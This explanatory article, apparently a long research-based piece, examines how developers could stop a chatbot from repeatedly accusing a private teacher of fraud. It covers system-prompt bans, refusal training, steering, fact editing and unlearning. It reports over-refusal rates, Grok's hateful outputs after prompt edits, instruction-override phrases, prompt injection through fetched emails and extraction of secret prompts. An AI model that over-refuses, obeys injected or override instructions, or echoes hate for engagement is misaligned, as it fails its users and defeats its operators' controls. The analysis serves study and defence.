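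The errors were spread unevenly. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If every answer had carried the same independent risk, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It managed 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Allowing four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions on which its answers varied.

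Errors that cluster on certain questions would undermine Google's defence of its search summaries. A user who asked one of those questions could ask it again and get another wrong answer.

A tester can also easily miss the variant that a model gets wrong. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants had only 11 wrong answers in total, so a tester who had tried only those three would have had little warning about the fourth.

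The 86% doesn't measure how often models defame people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail on everyday questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and no category tested claims about private individuals. The clustering, however, does apply to Marta Quill's case.

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for each case

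Statisticians have studied a very similar problem in *conformal prediction*, a method for putting a reliable range around a prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor fits a formula to some past patients and measures its errors on others. If 95% of those errors are no larger than 5 points, the doctor gives each new patient a range of 5 points on either side of the prediction.

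With a small correction for sample size, such ranges will be right for at least 95% of new patients, however bad the formula is. The proof requires only that old and new patients come from the same population, because a new patient's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. But the 95% is an average over all patients. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if young patients are rare and the ranges are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

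The doctor would prefer a guarantee that holds for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the measurements are fine enough, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients with this exact combination respond completely differently. Only an infinitely wide range is certain to be safe. A chatbot's nearest equivalent would be to refuse every question about Marta Quill, which would avoid defaming her but wouldn't help anyone asking about her.

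Even a weaker promise, such as 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the doctor's patients, is nearly as hard to keep. One crude solution is to be right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the errors then fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions, no method can do much better.

The same crude solution shows how low the average error rate would have to be to protect Marta Quill. To be sure that no more than 5% of the 200 answers about her were false, wherever the errors fell, the company could allow only ten damaging errors a month across all 3 billion answers. In the invented example, it makes 30,000. The theorem is about ranges for numbers rather than sentences, so it doesn't prove that chatbots face the same limit, but this arithmetic applies to any kind of error.

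Formal certificates for language models usually guarantee an average too. In *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a tester defines a population of prompts, draws some at random and calculates a range for the model's failure rate across that population. *Lumos* reports, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses for a prompt drawn at random from a hostile set. The certificate doesn't bound the failure rate for each individual prompt in that set. Narrower certificates can cover one exact text, but they don't cover other wordings of it.

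With further assumptions, the guarantee can hold for each case. If similar patients respond similarly, the doctor can learn about a new patient from the most similar earlier patients. For a chatbot, the matching assumption would be that similar questions have similar elicitation probabilities, but the rewording results from Angell and colleagues are good evidence against relying on it.

The impossibility proof also has an exception for cases that recur in exactly the same form. For example, the company can test "Who is Marta Quill?" in new chats, with the model and system prompt unchanged, until the 3/n bound is as low as it likes. But "marta quill fraud??" is a different question, so the earlier tests don't count toward its bound and the company has to start a new count.

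## Whether an instruction in the system prompt holds

The quickest way for a company to respond to Marta Quill's complaint is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "Never say that Marta Quill committed a crime." Every new chat includes that sentence as soon as the change goes live.

Nothing in the software enforces the instruction. It is text like the rest of the conversation, so it can at most make the accusation less likely.

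### How models rank instructions

A system prompt would be of little use if any user could cancel it by typing "Ignore your instructions." Developers therefore train their models on conversations in which two messages conflict, and reward the answers that follow the higher-ranked message. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers, calls this ranking of developer first, then deployer, then user a "prompt stack". In its example, a system prompt rules out content about real public figures and a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift, which a model that has learned the ranking should refuse to write.

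Models learn to prioritize the system prompt to very different degrees. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over things like format and word choice. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came in. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size.

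*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a larger study from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each conflict five times. Some system prompts banned a word, a topic or disparaging remarks, and others required accurate reporting. The user either asked directly for what was forbidden or made a request that led to it, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was banned. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. In a separate set of tests, the conflicting instruction was hidden in something the model had fetched, such as an email, and the models kept to the original task 69.6% of the time. Combined scores for the two sets ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Sterner wording in the system prompt helped some models more than others.

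McCauley and colleagues built a conflict into each of these tests, so the figures overstate how often instructions fail in ordinary use. But even a score of 97.8% means 440 failures in 20,000 tries, and Marta Quill needs a failure rate of about one in 20,000 to keep the monthly chance of a repeat below 1%.

### When the banned word is the likely one

When an ordinary user asks about Marta Quill, the system prompt has to overcome the model's tendency to write the accusation, not a competing instruction.

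Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often a ban manages this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". They included idioms, facts, common sense and some deliberately surreal sentences. For each prompt, Rana calculated P₀, the probability that the model would answer with the obvious word when nothing discouraged it. Rana then added an instruction not to use that word anywhere in the answer and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in all. This curve fits the results:

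p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula gives σ(−2.95), or about 5%, at P₀ = 0, where the model would never have used the word, and σ(−0.19), or about 45%, at P₀ = 1, where it was certain to use it. The measured rates were close, at 5% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for those with P₀ of 0.8 or above.

The ban therefore helped a lot where the word was nearly certain to appear, but it still failed in more than two answers out of five. If the same curve applied to Marta Quill, whose questions produce the accusation 30% of the time, the instruction would cut that rate to about 11%, reducing the false accusations from 60 a month to roughly 21.

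Banning a word the model was already unlikely to use could make that word more likely. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top-scoring answer contained the banned word. Of the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, 62 failed, and in those the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by only 2 points, because the probability was already low. Across all 1,004 prompts, the ban made the word very slightly more likely on average. Rana attributes this to priming, since an instruction that bans a word also has to mention it. A company that forbids an accusation its model hardly ever makes could therefore make that accusation more likely.

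Rana also looked inside the model to find where a ban fails. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and a researcher can calculate at each one what the model would answer if it stopped there. Up to layer 21, the probability of the obvious word stayed close to zero with or without the ban, and then it climbed. Among the prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, it ended at 93% or 94% without the ban. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 and fell back to 22% in the prompts where the model complied, but kept rising to 86% in the prompts where the model didn't.

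Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens (including the ban), and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In the last layer, attention lowered the obvious word's score by 1.2 when the ban worked and by 0.8 when it failed. The feed-forward network raised the score by 9.7 when the ban worked and by 12.4 when it failed. At a temperature of 1, the 2.7 difference multiplies the word's odds by about 15. In 40% of failures, the ban had clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

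To check that the late layers cause the difference, Rana copied activations from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. Copying any of layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In the prompts where the ban had worked, copying layer 27 raised the banned word's probability by 38 percentage points, so the ban's effect was present at that layer and the copying removed it. Where the ban had failed, copying the late layers lowered the probability by up to 15 points, so the activations there made the word more likely with the ban than without it.

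This explains how a ban can fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate for a commercial chatbot. Rana tested one small model on single-word answers, and the ban was in the user's message, next to the question, rather than in a system prompt. The curve also shows averages, and results varied widely among prompts with the same P₀.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found it hard to think of anything else. Each of the study's 5,000 prompts contained an instruction, such as not to mention the Eiffel Tower, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The banned word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler, and the effect was strongest when the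 filler was about a related subject. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest models tested, showed little or no effect.

Mann and colleagues' evidence is weaker than Rana's because they measured the probability of a word instead of having the models write answers, and any recent mention of a word can make a model more likely to repeat it. They traced the effect to a few attention components in the middle layers. Rana found that attention to the ban looked almost the same whether the ban worked or failed, so the mechanism may differ between models.

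### Larger models and longer prompts

Models also break coding instructions more often when those instructions go against their habits. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched how they would have written the code anyway. Compliance was about 9 percentage points lower for those that didn't match.

Models can follow instructions much more reliably when they reason before answering. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Italian on Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using any of the related words on a list. gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 72.2% of 194 cards with reasoning off and on 97.4% with it on. With reasoning on, it failed on five cards and no longer used the banned words themselves, but it did use words with the same root. An instruction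 about Marta Quill could fail similarly if the model avoided "fraudster" but wrote "defrauded".

A model can also break a ban by explaining it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test in which 15 models had to write without a particular letter. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, and 50 of those failures were refusals whose explanation contained the letter. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 146 times, and in 46 of those it used the letter while restating the rule. A chatbot that replies "I can't say that Marta Quill is a convicted fraudster" makes the same mistake, and the reader will probably suspect her.

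*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies odd habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but never did so when the question was just "2+5=7?". The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, built a program that searches for questions that trigger such failures. They ran it on Claude models first with no system prompt, then with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude. With the prompts, the failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce but did not disappear, and the researchers concluded that the prompts "do not solve these issues".

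The content of the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. In a related experiment, an open model called Tülu 3 had learned to deny true statements about inventors, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did this less often when other text came before the question, even when that text consisted of examples of the same mistake. Murray and colleagues suspect that extra text makes the conversation less like the short questions on which the model learned the habit. A company that adds a line about Marta Quill and then sees fewer accusations can't be sure that the meaning of the line caused the drop, and so can't be sure that the drop will last when the conversation changes.

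### One edited line, many answers

Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how much a small edit to a prompt can change. In one, early on 14 May, someone at the company changed the prompt of Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, without permission. xAI said in a statement reported by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

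The accident in July was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update added old instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) complained that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), its engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

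None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said they led Grok to set aside its "core values" to keep users engaged, and to echo whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. Someone who had read the lines beforehand might have expected rude replies, but probably not hate speech.

Outsiders can't easily check that account. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the three lines onto his blog and noted that the one about political correctness did not appear in the prompts xAI had published. Those prompts did include a similar line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI added that line over the 4 July holiday weekend, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), and removed it on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

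A week later, xAI used the prompt to stop a false answer, which is close to what Marta Quill wants. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the scandal and could answer "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for it. According to Willison, xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction. xAI could make both changes quickly because it didn't have to retrain the model, but it was working by trial and error.

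OpenAI had a milder problem when its models started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Willison, it begins "Never talk about goblins" and then lists raccoons, pigeons and several others, with an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request.

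OpenAI gave no figure for how well the line worked. It published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the goblins back. An instruction gives no protection against a user who can delete it, but a company can prevent deletion by keeping the prompt on its own servers.

### A line for Marta Quill

A system prompt's speed and breadth suit a problem like the goblins, because nobody is harmed if an answer still mentions one. They also make a prompt a sensible first response to Marta Quill's notice, particularly if the company words the prompt well. Rana suggests, without having tested the idea, telling a model what to write rather than naming what it must not write. The programming study found that positive instructions seem easier to follow. "Marta Quill is a schoolteacher" might therefore work better than "Never say that Marta Quill is a fraudster," though it would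 help less when a user asks directly about the fraud.

It would also do less harm if the prompt leaked. xAI and Anthropic publish prompts, and Neumann and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly got models to reveal secret ones. A line that forbids the accusation would put her name next to the word "fraudster" in a document that strangers could read.

The method becomes impractical as complaints add up. If 10,000 people each needed a line of 20 tokens, the company would have to add 200,000 tokens before every question, even unrelated ones. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which models became less consistent as the number of guidelines grew, or when the same guidelines came in a different order. The company could insert Marta Quill's line only in chats that mention her, but it would need a program that recognises her even without her name, in a question like "Who was that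 teacher who robbed the pensioners?"

The papers in the review disagree about how stable a prompt's effects are. Some found that ranking instructions keeps a model's behaviour consistent. In others, models followed lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones, or followed their instructions less closely over a long conversation. The papers date from 2022 to 2025, so many tested models weaker than today's. Their disagreement is still a reason not to assume that an instruction that works in one product will work in another, or will keep working after the developer updates the model.

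Governments have started to treat system prompts as evidence about a model's behaviour. A US executive order of July 2025 allows companies that sell AI to federal agencies to disclose a system prompt as part of showing that a model is politically neutral. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks developers to give system prompts to the people who evaluate their models. Neumann and colleagues warn that this can create a "false sense of control" unless somebody also tests what the model does. If the company answered Marta Quill's notice by showing her the new line, she would know what it had asked the model to do, but somebody would still have to check the answers that the next 200 people receive to find out whether it had worked.

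## Whether training, steering or editing can remove a statement from the model

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever made the model likely to accuse Marta Quill is still there in every new chat. To try to remove that cause, a developer can train the model to answer differently, shift its activations while it runs, or rewrite the weights behind a single fact.

### Training a model to refuse

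Refusal training often starts with example answers. People or another model write a good reply to each of many requests, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of that reply more likely. For example, a request for a nerve agent gets a polite refusal, and a question about mixing cleaning products gets a helpful warning.

In preference training, each request comes with two answers, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

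−log σ( β [ log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] )

p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability from a copy saved before this training began, and σ is the same function as in Rana's curve. β controls how close the model stays to the old copy. The quantity shrinks when the model favours the good answer over the bad one by more than the copy did. Training therefore pushes the two probabilities apart, but the formula does not set the bad answer's probability to zero.

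The same weights produce every answer, so adjusting them for one request also changes the answers to similar requests. Developers rely on this because they can't write an example for every dangerous question. The model learns a category, such as requests for help with weapons. Training is therefore much better suited to preventing help with nerve agents than to removing a single sentence about a schoolteacher.

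In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied how to stop a chatbot from discussing a named subject. In their example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not mention American ones. Training a separate model for every banned subject would work in principle, but each subject would need its own expensive set of examples, so they instead tried to teach a model to avoid whatever subject its system prompt named.

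The training data came from 162,000 generated conversations in which a chatbot ends up mentioning a banned subject. A model criticised the last reply in each conversation and rewrote it without the subject. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used the original reply as the bad answer and the rewrite as the good one. The test conversations were designed to lead towards subjects that were not in the training data.

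Before training, the smaller of the two models, with 7 billion parameters, mentioned the subject in 33% of conversations without a ban and in 36% when the system prompt banned it. After training, it mentioned the subject in 17% of conversations with the ban. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the rate with the ban fell from 34% to 15%, close to GPT-4's 13% without the extra training. Scores on general tests barely changed.

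These models are old and small, and current ones follow instructions far better. The more lasting result is that both trained models still mentioned the subject 34% of the time when the prompt didn't ban it. They had learned to obey a ban, so a company using this method would still have to write the line about Marta Quill into the prompt, and that line would have the same weaknesses as other such instructions.

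Ordinary refusal training has also improved since then. Developers report the results in *system cards*, which describe the tests a model went through before release. These tests measure how safely the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (*over-refusal*). A developer can easily improve one by making the other worse, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 answers harmful requests harmlessly at a high rate, and that its over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model.

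Progress is uneven, though. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. It also reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests, but they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, which suggests that it is hard to correct one behaviour by training without waiting for the next model. Because a behaviour can get worse from one model to the next, a developer that had trained the accusation away would have to test for it again after every release.

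Even a perfect score for refusing harmful requests would reveal little about Marta Quill, because nobody who asks about her is making one.

### Training a model to say it doesn't know

"Who is Marta Quill?" is an innocent question. A model that refused it would have to refuse questions about millions of other private people. To avoid the false accusation, the model has to detect that it has too little information and state that in its answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models tend to guess instead.

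Their first example is Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others and has to have seen that person's birthday, preferably many times. Models seldom get Einstein's wrong, but a private person's birthday may appear only once in the training data, perhaps in an obituary.

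The *singleton rate* is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after pretraining, a model's error rate on facts of this kind will be at least about as high as the singleton rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Many singletons imply that many other facts never appeared.

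The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms subtract only about half a percentage point each, which leaves 19% minus δ.

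That last term, δ, measures one kind of *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because correcting such a mismatch usually helps a model predict its training text. A model with no errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model is easy to build. It could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the common claim that false answers are inevitable, though few people would pay for such a limited chatbot.

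The theorem gives an average over arbitrary facts, so it doesn't predict that a model will call any particular teacher a fraudster. It does help explain why someone with little written about her is at greater risk than a celebrity. The theorem also assumes that the training data are correct. If a forum post accused Marta Quill of fraud, the model may have learned the accusation the same way it learned Einstein's birthday. Training it to admit ignorance would then help less, because it would already have an answer.

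Developers could train this guessing out of a model after pretraining, but the usual tests reward it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On those nine, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it says it doesn't know.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, and does better by abstaining, which scores zero. For accusations of crime, a developer might want a threshold of 99.9%, with a penalty of 999 points. The scheme depends on how well the model can judge its chance of being right, and a model that is confidently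 wrong about Marta Quill will still answer.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 makes up far fewer facts than Sonnet 4.6. If the accusation against Marta Quill is a guess, training that reduces made-up facts probably makes it rarer without anybody needing to know her name. Such training also helps people who have never complained, but the company can't target the improvement at her specifically.

### Steering the activations

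Steering is more direct. At a chosen layer, while the model is running, software changes the activations like this:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations (4,096 numbers in a typical small model) for one token. The *steering vector* v is a list of the same length that represents some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α is meant to push the model away from the behaviour. An engineer can switch the steering off at any time.

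Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a common way of finding v called *contrastive activation addition*. A researcher collects pairs of texts that differ only in whether the answer shows the behaviour, runs both through the model and records the activations. The vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

For Marta Quill, h⁺ could come from answers that accuse her and h⁻ from answers that don't. To estimate how large an effect the company would need, suppose every accusation begins with the word "convicted" and the steering acts at the last layer. A token's score is roughly uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is a fixed list of numbers for that token, so steering changes the score by α(uᵢ · v). Cutting the probability of an accusation from 30% to 1 in 20,000 means dividing the odds by about 8,600, so the score of "convicted" would have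 to fall by about 9 relative to the alternatives. That is far more than the 1.2 that last-layer attention produced in Rana's experiment.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes many steering failures to a poor match between a concept's vector and the tokens that express the concept. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering tended to work better where the two lined up. Some concepts were present in the activations but didn't line up with the output, and steering affected them only at late layers. If the vector lines up with unrelated tokens, steering changes the output unpredictably.

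Steering can also fail on some inputs even when it works on average. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Earlier research had found that steering changed the average answer in the intended direction for many behaviours, but had almost no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others. Steering vectors also worked less well on prompts that differed from those used to find them.

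Braun found that a steering vector is more reliable when the differences h⁺ − h⁻ all point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may not represent any of them well. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors differed noticeably but performed similarly, so better prompts are unlikely to make the vectors more reliable. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple a way to represent a behaviour.

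Braun found that steering vectors worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the distance between the two groups of activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in success across 50 behaviours, which makes it useless for predicting which vectors will work. Both results can be true, because groups that are far apart can still overlap if the activations in each are very spread out. But a developer would be unwise to rely on either measure without testing the model's answers.

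A vector that detects a concept well can even have the reverse effect when used for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports such vectors in the outputs of *attention heads*, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step. Adding one of these vectors makes the model express the concept less, so an engineer who subtracted one to suppress accusations would get more accusations.

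More elaborate tools have not clearly solved this. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that breaks activations into separate features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that simpler methods steered better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that autoencoders come close to a standard form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark if researchers use labelled examples to choose the features. Both papers mainly concern getting a concept into an answer, and keeping one claim out of every answer is a harder test.

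*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) comes closer to what Marta Quill needs, because it tests a way to stop models from answering when they should abstain. As the strength of the intervention rose from 1 to 3, the rate of such answers in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters fell from 38% to 15%. At a strength of 100, the rate was back at 38%. Eight of the ten models followed roughly this pattern, while two Gemma models kept improving at extreme strengths. The lowest rate for any model was 6.7%, so an engineer can't eliminate these errors by turning up the strength.

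Strong steering also makes the text worse, according to research that Braun cites, and it can change answers on other subjects. A vector built from accusations against Marta Quill would probably capture accusations in general. If the company applied it in every chat, the model might become less likely to mention real criminal convictions. The company could avoid this by applying the vector only in chats about her, if it could reliably recognise them.

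### Rewriting one fact

Model editing is meant to change a single fact in a model permanently. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marta Quill", "occupation" and "teacher". *Locate-then-edit* methods find a layer where the model seems to retrieve the fact, then alter that layer's weights.

Part of such a layer multiplies an input k by a table of weights W. Say k is the input when the model reads "Marta Quill", and the engineers want the output r instead of the current Wk. The simplest update that achieves this is:

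W′ = W + (r − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly r. For any other input x, the output moves by (r − Wk) times (k · x)/(k · k). An input very similar to k gets nearly the whole change, and one at right angles to k gets none. Changing the output for similar inputs is useful if x comes from another way of asking about Marta Quill, but harmful if x comes from a question about a different teacher. The edit may also miss a rewording that gives the model a very different input. Real methods such as ROME choose the update more carefully, but they still have to balance the risk of changing unrelated answers against the risk of missing rewordings.

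*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives examples of how researchers check an edit. After editing the model's answer to "What programming language was used to write OpenCV?", they also ask a reworded version, "What is the language of OpenCV?" To check for damage to other answers, they ask an unrelated question, such as who headed the Spanish Inquisition. They also test whether the model can use the new fact in its reasoning.

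*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports all four checks on a range of methods. Many earlier studies had reported nearly perfect results for single edits, but the results were much worse when Ren and colleagues let the models write their answers freely, as a chatbot does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. AlphaEdit is a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, and SCR leaves the weights alone and gives the model stored corrections to read. "Many edits" means the researchers applied a whole dataset of edits one after another.

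| | Edited question | Reworded question | Implied facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, one edit | 36 | 42 | 18 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43 | 24 | 9 | 13.5 |
| ROME, many edits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, many edits | 46 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| SCR, many edits | 90 | 90 | 45 | 15.5 |

After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to barely a third of the edited questions and lost most of its correct answers to unrelated ones. AlphaEdit did less damage but failed on about three-quarters of the reworded questions. It did better on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which after many edits answered 69% of the edited questions and 56% of the reworded ones correctly. On either model, a company that used AlphaEdit to correct a statement about Marta Quill would be wrong to assume that the correction had worked.

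Ren and colleagues found that edited reasoning models sometimes produced the right next token and then reasoned their way back to the old fact, or made up an explanation to reconcile the two. Most editing methods also did badly on events involving several people and details. A fraud conviction, for example, includes a crime, a court, a date and a sentence, and an engineer who edits one may leave the others unchanged.

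The damage adds up as developers make more edits in response to complaints. After 100 edits, ROME had reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tests almost to zero, while AlphaEdit had hardly reduced it.

Ren and colleagues have a theory of why a small edit can do so much harm. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction, they divide the size of the shift that an edit causes by the normal variation:

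R = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the shift, σ is the spread of the activations in a given direction, and n is the number of samples. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ ranged from 194 down to 0.0000034, so a shift too small to matter in the direction with the largest σ can be many times the spread in the direction with the smallest. After a single ROME edit, R was above 1 in nearly all of the 4,096 directions at the layers measured.

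The paper presents this as a hypothesis that others can test. Larger distortions were associated with worse results for ROME and a related method, MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Another method, MEND, pushed R above 1 in at most 14 directions per layer after one edit on the same model, yet it also collapsed after many edits. This kind of distortion may therefore be only part of the explanation.

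SCR's performance matters more in practice. It outperformed every method that changed the weights, although it answered more slowly and still got 10% of the edited questions wrong. When somebody asks about Marta Quill, a similar system could find a stored note that she is a teacher with no criminal record and add it to the conversation.

### Making a model forget

An edit has to put something in place of the old fact. In *machine unlearning*, the developer tries instead to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Most methods continue the training with two goals that pull against each other. They make the model worse at reproducing a *forget set* while keeping it good at a *retain set*, and a number λ sets the balance between the two:

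minimise (forget loss) + λ × (retain loss)

Researchers often test this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, who are in much the same position as Marta Quill. They first train a model on facts about the authors and then try to remove some of those facts. They usually check the result by asking each question once, at temperature zero.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled the answers as a chatbot does and drew 200 for each question. From these, they estimated the chance that at least one answer out of k would contain the forgotten fact. The model was small, with about a billion parameters. These are the averages over all questions at the most random setting they tried:

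| | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO, a widely used method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained from scratch without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE, a new method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Within 128 tries, a model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) still revealed about three-quarters of the facts the training was meant to remove. NPO looks fairly successful by the usual standard because it brought the model close to one that had never seen those facts.

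RULE, a method designed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, did far better. In each round of training, it samples many answers, finds the ones that still reveal a fact and adds them to the forget set, so the model learns to avoid other wordings of the fact as well as the original sentence. The model did not get worse at the questions it was supposed to keep answering. RULE worked less well on news articles, where its leak score rose from 0.15 for one answer to 0.50 for 16, on a scale from 0 to 1.

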